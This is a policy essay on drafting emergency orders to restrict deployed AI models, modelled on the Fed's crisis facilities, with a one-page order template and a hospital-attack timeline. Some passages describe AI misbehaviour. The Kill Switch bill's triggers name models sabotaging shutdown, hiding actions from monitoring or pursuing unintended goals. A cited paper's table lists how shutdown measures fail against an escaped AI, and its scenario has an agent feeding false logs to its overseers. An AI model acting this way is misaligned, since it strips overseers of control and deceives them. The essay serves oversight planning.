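| What the Fed reused | AI counterpart | Nearest example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Term sheet | A pre-drafted order, or an agreement the developer signs in advance | The Kill Switch bill |
| Legal file | A memo on which law permits the order and what it can't reach | The use of export controls in June |
| PIMCO, State Street and the clearing bank | Contracts with developers, cloud providers and evaluators | Voluntary testing before release |
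| Staff who had worked on the 2008 facilities | A standing roster, with deputies | The Super Intelligence Force |

The analogy is weakest for the term sheet. A company that disliked the price in the Fed's term sheet could ignore the offer, but a developer could not ignore an order to restrict a model. An agreement signed before an emergency would be closer to the Fed's offer. The developer would promise to disable certain functions on request, under stated conditions, in return for a narrow scope and a fixed end date. Such an agreement would need no new law. The government could also offer protection from lawsuits by customers who lose access, though that probably would require legislation.

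Lawyers writing the memo would have to record what each law can't do. Export controls, for example, cover foreign users but not an American criminal using the model in Ohio. Officials might also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center notes that the president's authority depends on the Act's definition of national defence, which includes homeland security and emergency preparedness. An attack on hospitals would probably fit. But presidents mainly use the Act to get companies to make things, so lawyers would have to argue that it also lets officials switch something off, and they should work through that argument before an emergency.

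The contracts matter because signing them takes time. PIMCO's took 12 days in 2008. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as evaluators. These centres already work with the relevant agencies, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. METR needed a developer's invitation in July, but these centres would not if the contract gave them access.

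The roster is the easiest part to write, but it may be the hardest to keep current, and it won't help much if the people on it have left. It should include the Commerce Department staff who handled the June order and the Anthropic staff who carried it out, since few others have done anything similar. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government has to start rebuilding its expertise now.

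### A one-page order

If Congress passed something like the Kill Switch bill, or a developer agreed to equivalent terms, a template for temporarily restricting a deployed model could fit on one page. The time limits here are illustrative.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Attackers are using the model in an attack that officials rate red or black on the government's cyber severity scale, or will probably do so within 72 hours, and closing individual accounts has not stopped them |
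| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Each has a named deputy |
| Scope | One capability of one model. The order may suspend the whole model only if the developer can't disable the capability separately |
| Exemptions | Approved security teams keep the capability. Hospitals, utilities and emergency services keep the rest of the model, or an earlier version if the order suspends all of it |
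| Evidence | Logs linking the model to the attack, an outside evaluator's test, a check on whether other models can do the same, and the developer's reply |
| Duration | 72 hours, renewable once for seven days. Anything longer needs a court's approval |
| Restoring service | The evaluator confirms that a fix works, officials find that the evidence was wrong, or the order expires |
| Publication | A public notice when the restriction takes effect, giving the model, capability, exemptions and end date. A report to Congress within seven days |

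The trigger uses a scale that officials already know. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) describes six levels, from white, for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to black, for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. Red, one step below black, covers severe incidents that are expected to have significant consequences. The scale rates the attack, not the model's part in it, so the template requires separate evidence about the model.

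The Kill Switch bill would instead let the Secretary issue an order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The others are a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A criminal attack on hospitals using a model might not qualify on the first morning, when nobody has died and the model is doing what the criminals asked. The bill also excludes structured testing, so it is unclear whether it would have covered the July attack on Hugging Face.

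Other proposals are vaguer. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI post on a risk management site, points out that neither California's recommendations nor the outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, specifies what evidence would justify an emergency order. Both came out in November 2026 and could still be revised to specify it.

The template's entries on scope and evidence could draw on the June order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not give details of the security concern. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes the company's explanation for the wider shutdown, that it "had no reliable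 way to verify nationality in real-time". The article also quotes Anthropic as saying that the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing this down, but officials should still check its claim about other models. If attackers can switch to a rival's model, restricting one model mostly hurts its customers. The template's scope should also rely only on distinctions the developer has already shown it can make.

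Cyber defenders need an exemption because they use the same AI abilities as attackers. The Brennan Center notes that Mythos 5, the more restricted of the two models, can help hospitals, banks and utilities find and fix security holes. The Kill Switch bill has no exemption for such users, but it directs the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules. It also lists moving users to a backup or an earlier version as a possible measure.

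The bill also sets no time limit on orders and no conditions for lifting them. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force while the request was pending. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and a failure to reply would count as a refusal. Under a 72-hour limit, most restrictions would end before the reply was due, so an appeal would matter mainly for renewals.

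In June, the conditions for restoring service emerged only during the shutdown. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that Anthropic worked with regulators on a new classifier, a filter that blocks attempts to exploit security flaws, and then restored access gradually. If the classifier had been requested in the letter, engineers could have started work on it that evening, though it is unclear how many of the 19 days that would have saved.

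### An attack on hospitals, hour by hour

At 1 a.m. on a Saturday, a hospital chain's computers lock up. By 7 a.m. its security firm has found that the malicious software gets its instructions from an AI model running on its developer's servers. The developer closes the accounts involved, but the attackers continue with hundreds of other stolen accounts. Officials decide to restrict the model's hacking abilities.

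| Step | Finished with a template | Finished without one | Hours saved on this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security firm traces the attack to the model | Saturday 7 a.m. | Saturday 7 a.m. | 0 |
| Officials reach the right people | 8 a.m. | 10 a.m. | 2 |
| Evaluator confirms the model's role | Noon | 6 p.m. | 4 |
| Lawyers settle the legal basis | 1 p.m. | Sunday 4 a.m. | 9 |
| Staff complete the order | 2 p.m. | Sunday 10 a.m. | 5 |
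| Secretary decides | 4 p.m. | Sunday noon | 0 |
| Developer disables the capability | 9 p.m. | Sunday 5 p.m. | 0 |

These durations are guesses to illustrate which steps take the most time. The template cuts the response from 40 hours to 20, and almost all of the saving comes from legal work, drafting and contracts. If the lawyers worked while the evaluator was testing, the restriction would take 32 hours without a template and 19 with one, a saving of 13 hours.

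The last step matters most. If the developer cannot disable the model's hacking abilities separately and needs three days to build a filter, the response takes 107 hours without a template and 87 with one, a saving of less than a fifth. The developer could switch off the whole model much sooner, but hospitals that use it for other work would lose it too.

This matches the Fed's experience in 2020, when old plans seem to have sped up the commercial paper announcement, but facilities opened quickly only if they could run on existing systems. The closest AI counterparts are the systems that developers use every day to suspend accounts and block requests, and a template should rely on them as far as possible. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down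 their models, and that the state have the power to order a shutdown. Verification is probably the more valuable part, because a drill would reveal that a company had no working way to shut down a model before anyone needed one.

Both responses in the table are careful. An official who skipped the evaluator's test and the developer's reply could send a letter by mid-morning on Saturday. The template's safeguards add several hours, which would be too long a delay in some emergencies.

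A faster restriction also doesn't always mean less harm. If the attackers reach another hospital every two hours, imposing the restriction 20 hours sooner would spare ten hospitals, but it would spare almost none if they can move to a downloaded model within an hour.

### Would an announcement calm anyone?

The Fed's promise of cash gave investors less reason to run, but announcing the restriction would not give criminals a similar reason to stop. If the Secretary announced it at 4 p.m., they would have five hours to do as much damage as possible or find another model.

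Other people would benefit from a warning. A hospital that uses the model to write up patient notes could switch to a backup. The developer could call exempt users privately at 4 p.m. and publish the notice at 9 p.m., though attackers inside a hospital's network might learn of the warning. That risk is also why exempt hospitals should not keep access to the model's hacking abilities unless a named security team is using them.

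An autonomous agent might read the warning itself, so even private notice to users could be a mistake. The Kill Switch bill would require developers to notify users "as soon as practicable", which leaves some room to wait until the restriction is in place.

If the blank template were published in advance, hospitals could see how long a restriction might last and prepare for it, much as companies could look up the Fed's 2008 terms. Attackers would learn roughly how much damage they could do before reaching the trigger, but they would learn less from a broad severity rating than from a precise number. The White House has chosen not to publish its testing framework, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so users can't plan around its terms.

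An announcement probably would not calm the wider public. It might reassure people that someone was acting, or it might lead them to conclude that the danger was worse than they had thought. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes the industry preparing for anger after a disaster.

### Where the comparison with the Fed is weakest

The Fed controls the money it lends, but the government does not run the AI models. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), lists six increasingly drastic ways to stop an AI system that has escaped control.

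| Measure | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing |
| Cutting network access and credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shutting down the building's computers | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
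| Forced disconnection from the internet | Network companies | One missed connection is enough |
| Cutting electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running |

Private firms have to carry out nearly all of these. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized company that adapts a licensed model for hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations while feeding the company false logs. The original developer can't switch it off, so there would be nobody useful to send the one-page order to. They conclude that officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly, and that existing proposals cover who should decide but not how to carry out the decision.

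The Fed also had more time between revisions. Three-month commercial paper worked much the same way in 2020 as in 2008, yet the money fund facility's old list of assets was out of date. AI systems change within months. The Kill Switch bill covers models whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million, and would have officials update its definitions every year. Annual updates may be too slow if cheaper models gain the same abilities.

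Some parts of a template age slowly, such as the rules on who decides, how long an order lasts and what officials must publish. The capability tests, the list of exempt users and the instructions for disabling a function could go out of date within three months. Keeping these three in separate annexes would let staff update them without revising the whole document.

The lack of a full earlier AI crisis to learn from is harder to fix. By 2020 the Fed knew which facilities had worked, what borrowers had paid and why one design had failed. The AI episodes of 2026 were one ordered withdrawal, some escapes from test environments and two training pauses, and none involved harm on the scale that a template is meant for. Exercises could provide part of the missing experience, but Nelson's Survival Binder shows how easily planners can prepare for the wrong crisis.

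### Should governments draft these measures in advance?

Several groups favor preparing in advance. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, wants the federal government to build up incident response, improve its awareness of risks and make policy more adaptable. It says the administration's AI Action Plan leaves open questions about who has the authority to act. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers in China commit to safety measures in advance, since Chinese rules require assessments and incident reports but do much less about preparedness. The June order is the best argument for advance drafting, because its missing details and unworkable scope made the disruption wider than officials had asked for.

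In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead emphasise societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. In the hospital case, resilience would mean offline backups, up-to-date software and staff who can work on paper for a day. These measures help whichever model the attackers use, including one they have downloaded.

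Resilience has the drawback that it must work in thousands of hospitals, while an order has to work at only a few developers. Governments can pursue both, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends building resilience and preparing for safeguards to fail. But a hospital that expects the government to switch off the attackers' model might spend less on backups, much as a money fund that expects a rescue might hold less cash.

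Critics of emergency powers worry more about who will use them. The Brennan Center treated the June order as a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. A ready-made order would make it easier for officials to act against a company they disliked. It could also make abuse easier to spot, because a court could compare officials' actions with the template's requirements.

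That protection works only if officials have to use the template. If Congress left the export-control route open, an administration could ignore the evidence and time limits and send another letter like the one in June.

The Fed's emergency programmes must be broad-based, which guards against similar favouritism. An order against a dangerous model usually can't meet that condition because it has to name a single company. The remaining safeguards are outside evidence, a short time limit, publication and court review, and officials in a hurry would be tempted to skip all of them.
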